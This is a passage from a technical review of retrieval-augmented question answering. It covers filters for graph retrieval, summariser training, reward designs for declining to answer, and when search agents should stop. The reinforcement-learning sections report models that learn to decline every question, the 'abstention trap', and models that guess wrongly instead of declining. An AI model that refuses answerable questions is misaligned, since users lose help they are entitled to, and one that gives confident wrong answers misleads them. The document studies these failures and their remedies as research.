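The similarity and PageRank filters did worse than no filter in all six rows. PageRank lowered scores most with SubgraphRAG, including by 15 points on WebQSP. This may be because SubgraphRAG retrieves separate triples, so a filter can break a chain by removing one of them, whereas it keeps or drops a path whole.

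GraphRAG-FI's filter improved every result, by between 0.6 and 5 points. (The gains that Guo and colleagues highlight in their text, such as 3.81% over RoG, are relative. In percentage points, that one averages 2.7.)

Integration is harder to judge. It raised the scores in the table further, but on CWQ it lowered F1 for all three retrievers compared with filtering alone, for example from 57.3 to 55.1 with RoG. F1 penalises wrong items in a list of answers, so the combined lists probably included more of them. Under KERAG's grading, a wrong item in a list can make an otherwise correct answer count as a hallucination. Guo and colleagues don't report M or H, and their answering model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 2023.

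They also tested the filter on noisier input by adding 30 irrelevant or false paths that GPT had written. With RoG, the added paths lowered the share of questions with a correct answer by only 0.9 points on WebQSP and 1.4 on CWQ. The filter recovered most of the loss on WebQSP and all of it on CWQ.

### Facts that matter as links

A fact can be essential even if it looks unimportant by itself. *Foresight-over-Graph* gives the example of asking which of a singer's songs won a certain award. After one hop, nothing distinguishes the winning song from the singer's other songs, so a strict filter may drop it, just as a path search can drop Film A before it reaches any earnings.

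To avoid this, the system searches ahead with a low threshold before making the stricter cut. A neural network then passes information from the far end of the search back towards the topic entity and scores the triples again, so a song linked to the right award gets a higher score. Without this feedback, the share of CWQ questions for which the first answer was correct fell from 80.2% to 68.4%. On WebQSP, which has shorter chains, it fell only from 89.7% to 86.9%. A triple that misses the threshold in one round can also return in the next.

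In *Ex-GraphRAG*, Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) examined which retrieved nodes influence a system's output. A normal graph neural network mixes information from neighbouring nodes in a way that makes it impossible to tell exactly how much each one contributed. The team replaced it with a network that adds up separate contributions, so each node has an exact score. They tested it on STaRK-Prime, a set of biomedical questions, using Llama 3.1 8B to write the answers.

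One question was which tablets or capsules act on a protein called MAPK1. Of the 200 retrieved nodes, three proteins accounted for about 60% of the total score. But these high-scoring nodes had few direct links to one another. Low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes and protein families, connected them. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring nodes and their immediate neighbours broke the graph into separate pieces.

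The team then kept only the 25 highest-scoring nodes for each question. The table shows the share of questions whose first answer was correct with narrow and with wide retrieval.

| Material given to the model | One-hop retrieval | Multi-hop retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Everything, with the top 25 nodes marked | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| Only the top 25 nodes | 25.7% | 21.2% |

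Kor Sade and colleagues report a 28% relative loss for multi-hop retrieval. The absolute loss was 8.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for one-hop retrieval. The wide search also did worse than the narrow search when both were followed by the same harsh cut, so in this case the filter more than cancelled out the benefit of searching further.

They attribute the loss to the missing links. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate this cause, because the cut removed every low-scoring node and not just the connecting ones. In the MAPK1 example, the top three nodes were all proteins while the answers were drugs, so some of the loss could come from cutting the answers themselves. A better test would be to put the connecting nodes back and check whether the results recover. The evidence also comes from one dataset, with only one question examined in detail and no error bars.

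In the film example, a filter could cause a wrong answer if it kept the director and all the earnings but dropped the film titles. The model would then have the figure of 120 million but nothing linking it to a particular film.

### Too many candidates

Searching further gives a filter more candidates to choose from. *PAGE-RAG* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this with text, using a system that retrieves 20 candidates for each question and links sentences that are adjacent or mention the same entity. The system then scores chains of linked sentences and passes at most five sentences to the answering model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A chain scores higher if its sentences fit the question and share an unusual entity, and lower if they share one that appears almost everywhere. The system adds a chain only if it contributes something the selected sentences lack.

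In one case, the question was when the first mosque opened in the place where the Tobolar Copra plant is. The five highest-ranked sentences were about mosques in other countries, and the model answered 1970. The sentences it needed, which locate the plant in Majuro and date Majuro's first mosque to September 2012, ranked 13th and 15th. PAGE-RAG moved both into the top five, and the model answered correctly.

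PAGE-RAG averaged an F1 of 65.0 across three question sets, compared with 58.0 for passing on the five highest-ranked sentences. Without the scores for whether linked sentences support an answer, its F1 fell to 50.6. As with PageRank, choosing material mainly for its connections was worse than not using the graph.

The team then added irrelevant documents to the candidates, while still limiting the answering model to five sentences. The last column shows F1 for the five highest-ranked sentences from the original search.

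| Question set | No documents added | 5 added | 10 added | 20 added | Original top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.9 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 65.7 | 67.8 |
| MuSiQue | 56.0 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63.2 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 55.4 | 54.0 |

With 20 added documents, PAGE-RAG lost between 5.3 and 7.9 points, and the first five documents caused at least half of each loss. The filter must have given the model worse sentences rather than more of them, because the model's input never grew beyond five sentences.

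The added documents came from outside the original top 20, so a system that used only the original top five would not have included them. With 20 added, PAGE-RAG was only slightly better than that simple system on two question sets, and it was worse on HotpotQA. A filter that works well on a moderate number of candidates may therefore lose most of its advantage when the search widens. The study measures only F1, so it doesn't show whether the lost answers were replaced by wrong answers or by no answer.

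### How to judge a filter

The most direct check is to measure retrieval recall before and after the filter. Recall should cover all the facts a question needs, because small losses add up. Suppose a filter keeps each necessary fact with 95% probability, independently of the others. The film question needs six triples, three for the films she directed and three for their worldwide earnings. The filter would keep all six only 74% of the time, though the model could still answer correctly if the missing triple concerned Film C.

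A filter's designers can also choose a recall target first and accept whatever reduction in noise follows. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known relevant passages to set a threshold that should keep the target share of relevant material. On two collections, the method reached its target while cutting the retrieved text to between a half and a third of its original length. A target for individual passages is still weaker than one for whole questions, for the reason above.

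Comparing a filter with one that uses meaningless scores helps show whether the scores matter. *ISO-RAG* (2026), which prunes links in a graph, reached its best recall, 87%, after removing 32% of them. With no pruning or with random scores, recall was about 72%. When the researchers shuffled the real scores among the links, the filter removed up to 75% of them and results fell sharply. Pruning can raise recall in a system that ranks its results, because irrelevant links no longer draw the search away from the right ones.

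Recall doesn't show what the model does with the remaining material, so M and H are needed as well. Together, the three measures can distinguish cases that look alike if only accuracy is reported:

| Recall | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Without the distractors, the model finds the right answer |
| Unchanged | Rises | Falls | Without the distractors, the model declines instead of guessing |
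| Falls | Rises | Unchanged | The filter removes answers, and the model declines |
| Falls | Unchanged | Rises | The filter removes answers, and the model guesses |

Replacing a wrong answer with a missing one raises T by as much as replacing a right answer with a missing one lowers it. A filter can therefore lose some right answers and still improve T, as long as it prevents more wrong ones. KERAG's results could fit the second row, or a mixture of the second and third. Its recall without the filter would help to show which, but Sun and colleagues don't report it.

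## How much depends on the model that writes the answer?

After the search and the filter, the summariser has to select the relevant triples, combine them, and either answer or decline. Most of KERAG's wrong answers arose at this stage, after the search had found the necessary facts, so a better summariser could prevent more of them than a better search could.

### Reasoning step by step

KERAG's prompt asks for a short answer and includes the instruction "Please think step by step". Sun and colleagues also use a plain prompt, which differs only in leaving out that instruction. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. With the plain prompt, the model has to answer the film question by naming a film straight away. With the reasoning prompt, it can rule out Film D, then write that A, B and C earned 120, 90 and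 60 million, before it names a film.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the summariser, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Writing out the reasoning for hundreds of questions by hand would take a long time, so they had a language model produce it:

1. A language model reads each training question and writes step-by-step reasoning and an answer.
2. A language model compares that answer with the reference answer.
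3. If the answer is correct, the reasoning and the answer become the training example. If it is wrong, the team discards the reasoning, and the example pairs the plain prompt with the reference answer.
4. The summariser trains on both kinds of example together.

About 82% of the examples, or roughly 490 of the 604 training questions, contained reasoning. Checking only the answer lets some bad reasoning through. For example, a model that always picked the first film in the list would also answer Film A.

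A larger problem is that very few of the examples can end in "I don't know". If the generating model declined to answer a question, its reply wouldn't match the reference answer, which would then replace it. The summariser therefore learns to answer even questions that the generating model could not.

### The effect of reasoning and of fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tested KERAG without each of these features. The version without reasoning uses a plain summariser, which they also fine-tuned.

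| Version | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.2% (423) | 6.6% (38) | 20.2% (117) | 0.529 |
| Without fine-tuning | 62.6% (362) | 20.1% (116) | 17.3% (100) | 0.453 |
| Without reasoning | 64.9% (375) | 0.3% (2) | 34.8% (201) | 0.301 |

With reasoning, there were 84 fewer wrong answers, 48 more right answers and 36 more missing answers. On balance, reasoning turned some wrong answers into right ones and others into "I don't know". Writing out the steps may allow a model to detect that a figure it needs is missing before it names a film.

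Fine-tuning reduced missing answers by 78, while right answers rose by 61 and wrong answers by 17. About 78% of the net gain in answers was right, compared with 62% when KERAG searched beyond one hop. Chance could explain the rise in wrong answers but not the rise in right answers. Accuracy rose most for obscure entities, from 57.4% to 70.7%.

No version lacks both features, which makes their separate effects harder to judge. Sun and colleagues write that plain reasoning prevented hallucinations on 18% of questions, mostly by producing "I don't know" instead. That figure seems to come from comparing the bottom two rows of the table, which differ in fine-tuning as well as reasoning. The plain summariser probably learned from reference answers alone, which could explain why it almost never declined to answer.

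Removing reasoning from KERAG's summariser lowered T by 0.228, about four times as much as limiting the search to one hop. With a one-hop search and the reasoning summariser, KERAG had a T of 0.474, well above its score with a wide search and the plain summariser. So a system with a weak summariser may gain more from improving it than from searching further.

### Changing the underlying model

Sun and colleagues also ran the whole system with other models.

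| Search and models | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, standard models | 58.7% | 30.1% | 11.2% | 0.474 |
| Exhaustive, Llama-3.1-8B throughout | 71.3% | 8.0% | 20.8% | 0.505 |
| Exhaustive, standard models | 73.2% | 6.6% | 20.2% | 0.529 |
| Exhaustive, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.6% | 13.5% | 10.9% | 0.647 |

With DeepSeek-V3, H fell to about the level of the standard models' one-hop search, while accuracy stayed at the level of their wide search. Compared with that wide search, there were 54 fewer wrong answers, 14 more right answers and 40 more missing answers out of 578 questions.

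The swap may have changed the planning as well as the answers, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the stronger model helped by making fewer planning errors. But the summariser seems to explain their results better. The standard system already uses an 8B model to write answers, so the second row of the table differs from the third only in its planner. Replacing the 70B planner with an 8B one added only three wrong answers. The standard planner left only about 19 questions without the necessary information, so better retrieval could not have removed 54 wrong answers. A stronger planner might also leave out more distractors, but switching off the filter completely had added only 17 wrong answers.

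Some of DeepSeek-V3's caution may come from a lack of fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues describe fine-tuning only for the Llama summariser. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 in the same way might recover some missing answers, but it could also bring back some wrong ones.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training on reference answers teaches a model to answer every time. Reinforcement learning can also teach it when to decline. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better replies more likely. A common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each reply with the others in its group:

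advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. A two-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A three-way reward uses the same points as T, so declining earns 0 instead of −1. The table shows the advantage that declining gets under each reward.

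| Replies in the group | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| One declines, one is wrong | 0 | +1 |
| One declines, one is correct | −1 | −1 |
| One declines, one is wrong, one is correct | −0.71 | 0 |

In the top row, the two-way reward gives "I don't know" the same low score as a wrong answer, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. In the other two rows, the reward trains the model not to decline, and over many questions it stops declining.

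In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on CRAG with both rewards. The table gives their CRAG results with retrieved documents in the input for Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind KERAG's summariser.

| Training | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 0.053 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% | 0.014 |
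| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 0.208 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 0.372 |

Fine-tuning on reference answers eliminated missing answers, much as in KERAG's plain summariser. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

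The skill also carried over to question sets outside the training data. On HotpotQA, H fell from 49.0% to 14.9% and accuracy rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On the harder MuSiQue, H fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, mostly because the model declined about 69% of the questions.

These figures aren't directly comparable with KERAG's because they were measured on retrieved documents rather than graph facts. No published study seems to have used a three-way reward to train a summariser on the output of a wide graph search, though KERAG's summariser would be an obvious one to try.

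### When a model learns to decline everything

Training with a fixed three-way reward can also make a model decline too many questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions from Natural Questions and found that the share of "I don't know" replies often rose sharply early in training while accuracy fell. In the worst case, with 64 questions per batch, the model ended up declining every question.

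Early in training, most groups that change how often the model declines contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". Declining gets a positive advantage in these groups, so the model declines more often, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

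Their remedy changes the reward for declining to answer and splits training into two stages. Declining earns −1 if any reply in the group for that question is correct, and +1 if none is. In the first stage, half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

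Both parts of the method matter. When the first stage used only the simpler reward, the model completely stopped declining to answer. The second stage couldn't fix this because no "I don't know" replies were left to reward. Using the new reward from the start gave an accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 42.7% for the full method.

The table shows results on Natural Questions for Llama-3.1-8B, apparently without retrieval.

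| Training | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.166 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.234 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.260 |

KARL recovers right answers but also produces more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of model and question set. Its H was higher than with the fixed reward in all eight, and its T was higher in seven, though they rank methods by their own score.

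*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in models that run their own searches. After a model was trained for correctness alone, its accuracy rose from 41% to 51% and its "I don't know" replies fell from 19% to 4%, so wrong answers rose from 40% to 45%. The same pattern appeared when KERAG searched further. A bonus of 0.5 for declining, given only when no reply in the group was correct, led a model to decline hard questions instead of attempting them. The paper's remedy mostly withholds the bonus until accuracy stops improving.

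### Why the collapse is hard to reverse

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should in principle prevent a collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the penalty can fail. If the model answers with probability *p*, the reward and the penalty both affect the choice between answering and declining in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.001 at *p* = 0.001, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push from either one to start answering again.

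Researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 500 questions it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge and lost only the tendency to answer. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

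According to Che and colleagues, collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, which with rewards of +1 and −1 means getting fewer than half right. They suggest that retrieval helped TruthRL avoid this. That is plausible, since Llama-3.1-8B got 50.7% of the CRAG questions right when it answered all of them with retrieved documents. But retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because without it the two-way version answered only 42.8% correctly, yet training with the three-way reward still left accuracy at 38.7%. The condition may be necessary for collapse but not sufficient.

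Their solution is to remove "I don't know" from training. The model always answers and reports how confident it is, and the reward depends on both the answer and the accuracy of the reported confidence. The system applies a confidence threshold only when it is in use. In their tests, this raised both accuracy and the share of questions above the threshold. It also lets the system's owner change the penalty for wrong answers without retraining the model. But they tested it only on short questions without retrieval, using training data chosen to make collapse possible.

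### How large should the reward be?

If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and declining *r*, a model with a probability *q* of being right expects 2*q* − 1 from answering. It should answer when

*q* > (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* on CRAG with retrieval.

| Reward for declining | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
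|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 0.308 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 0.372 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 0.347 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points but right answers by another 6.1 points. A reward of 0 gave the highest T, which isn't surprising because T also counts a missing answer as 0.

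The same reward can have very different effects on different models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions without retrieval. With the reward for declining set at −0.5, neither model declined any questions. At 0.3, Granite-3.3-2B declined all of them, while Qwen-3-4B declined 41% and got 10.3% wrong. Qwen's T at that setting was 0.377, almost the same as the 0.381 it scored before training when given the option to decline. Training made it more cautious, but it lost about as many right answers as wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

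A single fixed reward also doesn't adjust for how hard each question is. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia over several steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained it without first showing it examples of good searches, a reward of 0.05 for declining led it to decline 99.9% of questions. This makes sense under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers, so in a group with no correct answers, a bonus of 0.05 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

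They then tied the starting reward to *p*, the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly:

reward for declining = 1 − *p*^γ

A low γ encourages the model to answer. For a question with a 30% chance of success, the reward for declining is 0.7 when γ is 1 but only about 0.21 when γ is 0.2. The method also lowers the reward if the model declines more often than expected during training. The table gives averages over three sets of multi-hop questions, for models first trained on example searches.

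| Reward for declining | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| By difficulty, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| By difficulty, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

With H at about 28%, adjusting the reward for difficulty gave 4 points more accuracy than a fixed reward. At the stricter settings, it added 2 points of right answers but also nearly 2 points of wrong ones, so it had no clear advantage.

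### Training on missing evidence

All these methods score the final reply, so a model can earn a reward by remembering the answer and ignoring the retrieved passages. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train the answering model to assess the evidence before it answers. They make sure the retrieved passages include the evidence in half of the examples, and replace it with distractors in the other half, keeping the number of passages the same.

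The model gets 0.5 points for using the right format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can get more points by quoting the key sentences and answering correctly. If it isn't, the model can still offer an answer from memory with a warning, but it gets no points for that answer. In the film example, one training input might contain all the earnings, and another only the home earnings. The model would have to learn that the second input doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, even though it looks relevant.

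This suits the problem with wide search because distractors appear in both halves of the data, so the model can't treat them as a sign that the answer is missing. Zhao and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 annotated samples achieved higher overall accuracy than much larger models and balanced answering and declining well. They tested it on retrieved text, but a graph search can return hundreds of short facts instead of a few passages.

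## When should a system stop searching, and when should it decline to answer?

After each retrieval step, a system can search again, answer, or abstain. Abstaining on the film question after one hop is premature, because another hop would find the earnings. Abstaining may be the best choice once the search has gone as far as the graph allows.

Answering earns an average of 2*q* − 1 points towards T, where *q* is the probability of being right, and declining earns 0. Searching again is worth the score the system can expect afterwards, minus a penalty for the search. Suppose a model that has only the four film titles has a 40% chance of guessing correctly, so answering is worth −0.2. If another hop has a 90% chance of finding the earnings, and the model would then be right 80% of the time, searching again is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 before the penalty, assuming the system declines if it doesn't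 find them. If the graph has no earnings figures, another hop is worth nothing and the system should decline.

A real system doesn't know these probabilities. KERAG and CacheRAG prompt a model to judge whether the search has found enough. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the model either answers or searches one hop deeper, up to a maximum depth. Tests on text search suggest that models are poor at this judgement.

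### Searching for answers that don't exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested how search affects whether a model declines to answer (*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2026). They compiled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the unanswerable ones with answerable questions of similar length and meaning.

| Why there is no answer | Unanswerable | Answerable |
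|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Too vague | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

Nine models answered the questions without search, and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches each. Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions a model got right. Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer.

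| | Without search | With search | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 55.5% | 68.8% | +13.3 | +24.0% |
| Abstention accuracy | 54.7% | 47.7% | −7.0 | −12.8% |

The text of the paper gives only the relative changes, which are easy to mistake for percentage points.

One small model accounts for most of the fall in abstention. Hermes3-3B declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. Across the other eight models, the average abstention rate fell by about 2.5 points, while answer accuracy rose by about 12.6 points. (The nine models' individual rates average 53.6% without search, not the published 54.7%.) Search made most of these models only slightly worse at declining, though they weren't good at it without search either. They did worst on vague questions, declining 27.7% without search and 22.0% with it.

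Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could make. Overall accuracy in the table is the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy. Cost is the number of tokens per correct response, counting each input token as a quarter of a generated token and each search as 500 tokens.

| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct response |
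|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Answer accuracy peaked at around seven searches, but abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with 19. Overall accuracy was therefore highest at three searches, and further searches added a lot of cost without improving it. The trend is more informative than the absolute costs, because o4-mini's cost in the main comparison was only about 1,020 with up to ten searches.

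To see how many searches were unnecessary, the team took six models' correct responses and ended the searching in each at earlier and earlier points. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have given the same result.

### Why models keep trying

People mostly write down what they know, so a search rarely returns a page stating that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into "positive" ones, which seem to support an answer, and "negative" ones, which suggest there isn't one. Six models declined only 16% to 20% of the questions when all the documents were positive, but 89% to 99% when all were negative. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents were negative.

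This comparison doesn't prove that negative documents cause models to decline to answer, because questions that attract them may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. In a more direct test, the team added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection. Abstention accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked many of these documents too low to retrieve them.

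A knowledge graph probably contains even less negative evidence, since a triple normally records something true. If a graph lists no musicals for a director, she may never have made one, or she may have made one that nobody entered.

Changing the prompt worked better than changing the documents. Xie and colleagues tried telling the models they could decline, showing them examples of good refusals, and having them judge whether a question was answerable before answering. The table gives averages over six models.

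| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Permission to decline | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of refusals | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-assessment first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Artificial negative documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

On average, all three prompts raised abstention accuracy by at least 10 points and lowered answer accuracy by less than 2. They also lowered costs, since a model that declines early makes fewer searches. But answer accuracy fell by 5.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B with the prompt that permitted it to decline, and by 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini with the self-assessment prompt.

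### No answer, or a failed search?

Xie and colleagues deliberately used questions with no answer, so that failed searches wouldn't affect the results. Most of KERAG's missing answers after one hop were different. They fell sharply when it searched further, so many of those questions were answerable and the search had simply stopped short. A system can lack an answer for at least three reasons, and each needs a different response:

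| Reason | Film example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer | It asks for her highest-earning musical, and she has made none | Decline, and explain the false premise |
| The source lacks a fact | The graph has no worldwide earnings for Film A | Decline, or try another source |
| The search stopped short | The system has the titles but not the earnings | Search again |

In all three cases, the model has related material that doesn't answer the question. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that tries to give the user a specific reason for declining. The system distinguishes between topics that its knowledge base doesn't cover and topics that it covers without the required information.

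Search agents, models that choose their own searches, often fail to react when evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that deleting the main evidence for a question made every model tested decline to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often. Training can make this worse. Search-R1 trains a model to search by rewarding answers that exactly match the reference, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way cut the share of deleted-evidence questions it declined from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

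### Stopping too late and too early

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, measured how often a model trained with Search-R1 searches for too long. The 7-billion-parameter model could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. Before each search, Luo had a model answer from the material collected so far, without affecting the search.

Of 523 searches on 200 HotpotQA questions, 143 (27.3%) came when a correct answer was already available. These searches affected 70 questions. The final answer was still right for 60 of them, so the extra searching only wasted time, but it was wrong for the other 10. KERAG's published totals can't show how many right answers become wrong after a wider search, but here it happened on 5% of questions. Some of the early answers may have been lucky guesses, since Luo checked only whether they matched the reference answer.

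Stopping the search at the perfect time would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, a small gain compared with the benefit of searching at all. When every question was answered after the same number of searches, accuracy was 18.5% with no searches, 43.0% with two and 47.0% with four.

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, found that search agents can search too long or stop too early. They ran two sizes of Qwen2.5 as agents that break a question into smaller ones and search for each. The 3-billion-parameter agent used all eight rounds it was allowed on 78% to 88% of questions. The 7-billion-parameter agent almost always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the retrieved text supported every step of the reasoning.

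Making the larger agent continue on those questions raised exact matches by 2.7 to 8.2 points across three question sets. On the 511 HotpotQA questions where it had stopped too early, continuing until every step had support raised exact matches from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using the full budget gave 31.1%, so most of the benefit came from finding the missing evidence, and little came from stopping once the agent had found it. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar result from the SeekBench benchmark, where agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

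Asking a model to apply a stopping rule itself doesn't seem to work well, at least with small models. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents often rated what they had found as useless and then kept querying the same source. Qwen3-8B stopped sooner when it was allowed to answer from memory, but it did so regardless of the evidence. When the prompt stated a search budget, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tended to answer at the limit, wherever it was set. Every model tested did worse with a stopping rule in its prompt than when the surrounding program enforced the rule.

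### Rules that stop the search from outside

A program can watch whether the answer has settled. Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, propose a rule of this kind for a system that ranks passages once and then shows the model one more of them in each round, up to five:

1. The model reads the passages so far and writes a short answer.
2. The program ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and compares the answer with the one from the previous round.
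3. It measures how strongly the model preferred the first token of its answer to the next most likely token.
4. It converts that margin into a probability of being right, using a curve fitted to 100 questions with known answers. Each round has its own curve.
5. It stops if the answer has repeated and the probability is above 0.25.

In one example, the model had to name a 1979 Shakespeare film featuring a certain poet. Given one passage, it answered *Titus Andronicus*, with an estimated probability of 0.30. A rule based on probability alone would have stopped the search there. The next passage was about *The Tempest*, and the model switched to that answer, with a probability of 0.81. In the third round it repeated this correct answer at 0.80, and the search stopped.

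The program uses the token margin because the models' stated confidence was nearly useless. When asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, the models gave a 5 in 96.5% of rounds.

Across three models and two question sets, TASR averaged an F1 of 57.4 with 3.13 rounds per question. Always using five rounds gave 60.5, so the rule used 37% fewer rounds but scored 3.1 points lower. Always using three rounds gave 54.0, but nearly all of TASR's advantage over that came from one model, Gemma, which gained 8.6 points. The other two gained 1.5 and 0.2. On nine further combinations of model and question set, which used open searches of Wikipedia, the average gain was only 0.7 points. A fixed limit of three rounds would often do about as well.

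TASR's typical error is to stop on a wrong answer that happens to repeat. Without the probability threshold, about 3% of runs stopped this way before the needed passage had appeared, and the threshold prevented roughly half of these errors. Repetitive material could make the problem worse. In *EchoSpec*, passages that echoed one another filled the top search results and ended searches early. Agents reached the main evidence in 20% to 31% of runs with eight echoes, compared with 53% to 72% when there was one echo.

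The rule also never declines to answer, because it returns the latest answer if five rounds pass without a stop. A threshold of 0.25 is too low to justify an answer under T, where a system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 50%. A system could use TASR to end the search and then apply a stricter threshold before answering, but Kieback and colleagues didn't test this.

HALT checks the evidence instead of the answer. Before the search starts, a model lists the claims that the evidence must support, one for each step of the reasoning. After each round of searching, a second model compares every claim with the new sentences and labels it matched, partly matched or unsupported. The search ends only when every claim has a match.

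| Change with HALT | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rounds, 3B agent, claims taken from the benchmark's answer notes | −45% | −37% | −20% |
| Search rounds, 3B agent, claims written from the question | −18% | −17% | −2% |
| Exact matches, 7B agent made to continue, claims written from the question | +7.1 points | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |

A real system has no answer notes, so the bottom two rows show the realistic settings. When the claims were written from the question, statistical tests ruled out a loss of more than 2 points in exact matches for the 3B agent. Checking the claims took more tokens than it saved, but the checks could run in parallel, so the average time per question on HotpotQA fell from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds.

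HALT rarely stops a search when retrieval is poor. When Roh and Han switched from a small pool of passages to all of Wikipedia, the share of HotpotQA questions with a full set of matches fell from 67.6% to 6.4%, even with claims from the answer notes. On those questions, 39.1% of answers matched the reference, compared with 10.9% overall. An answer with a full set of matches is therefore more likely to be correct, but it can still be wrong. A system that declined to answer without a full set would leave almost every question unanswered.

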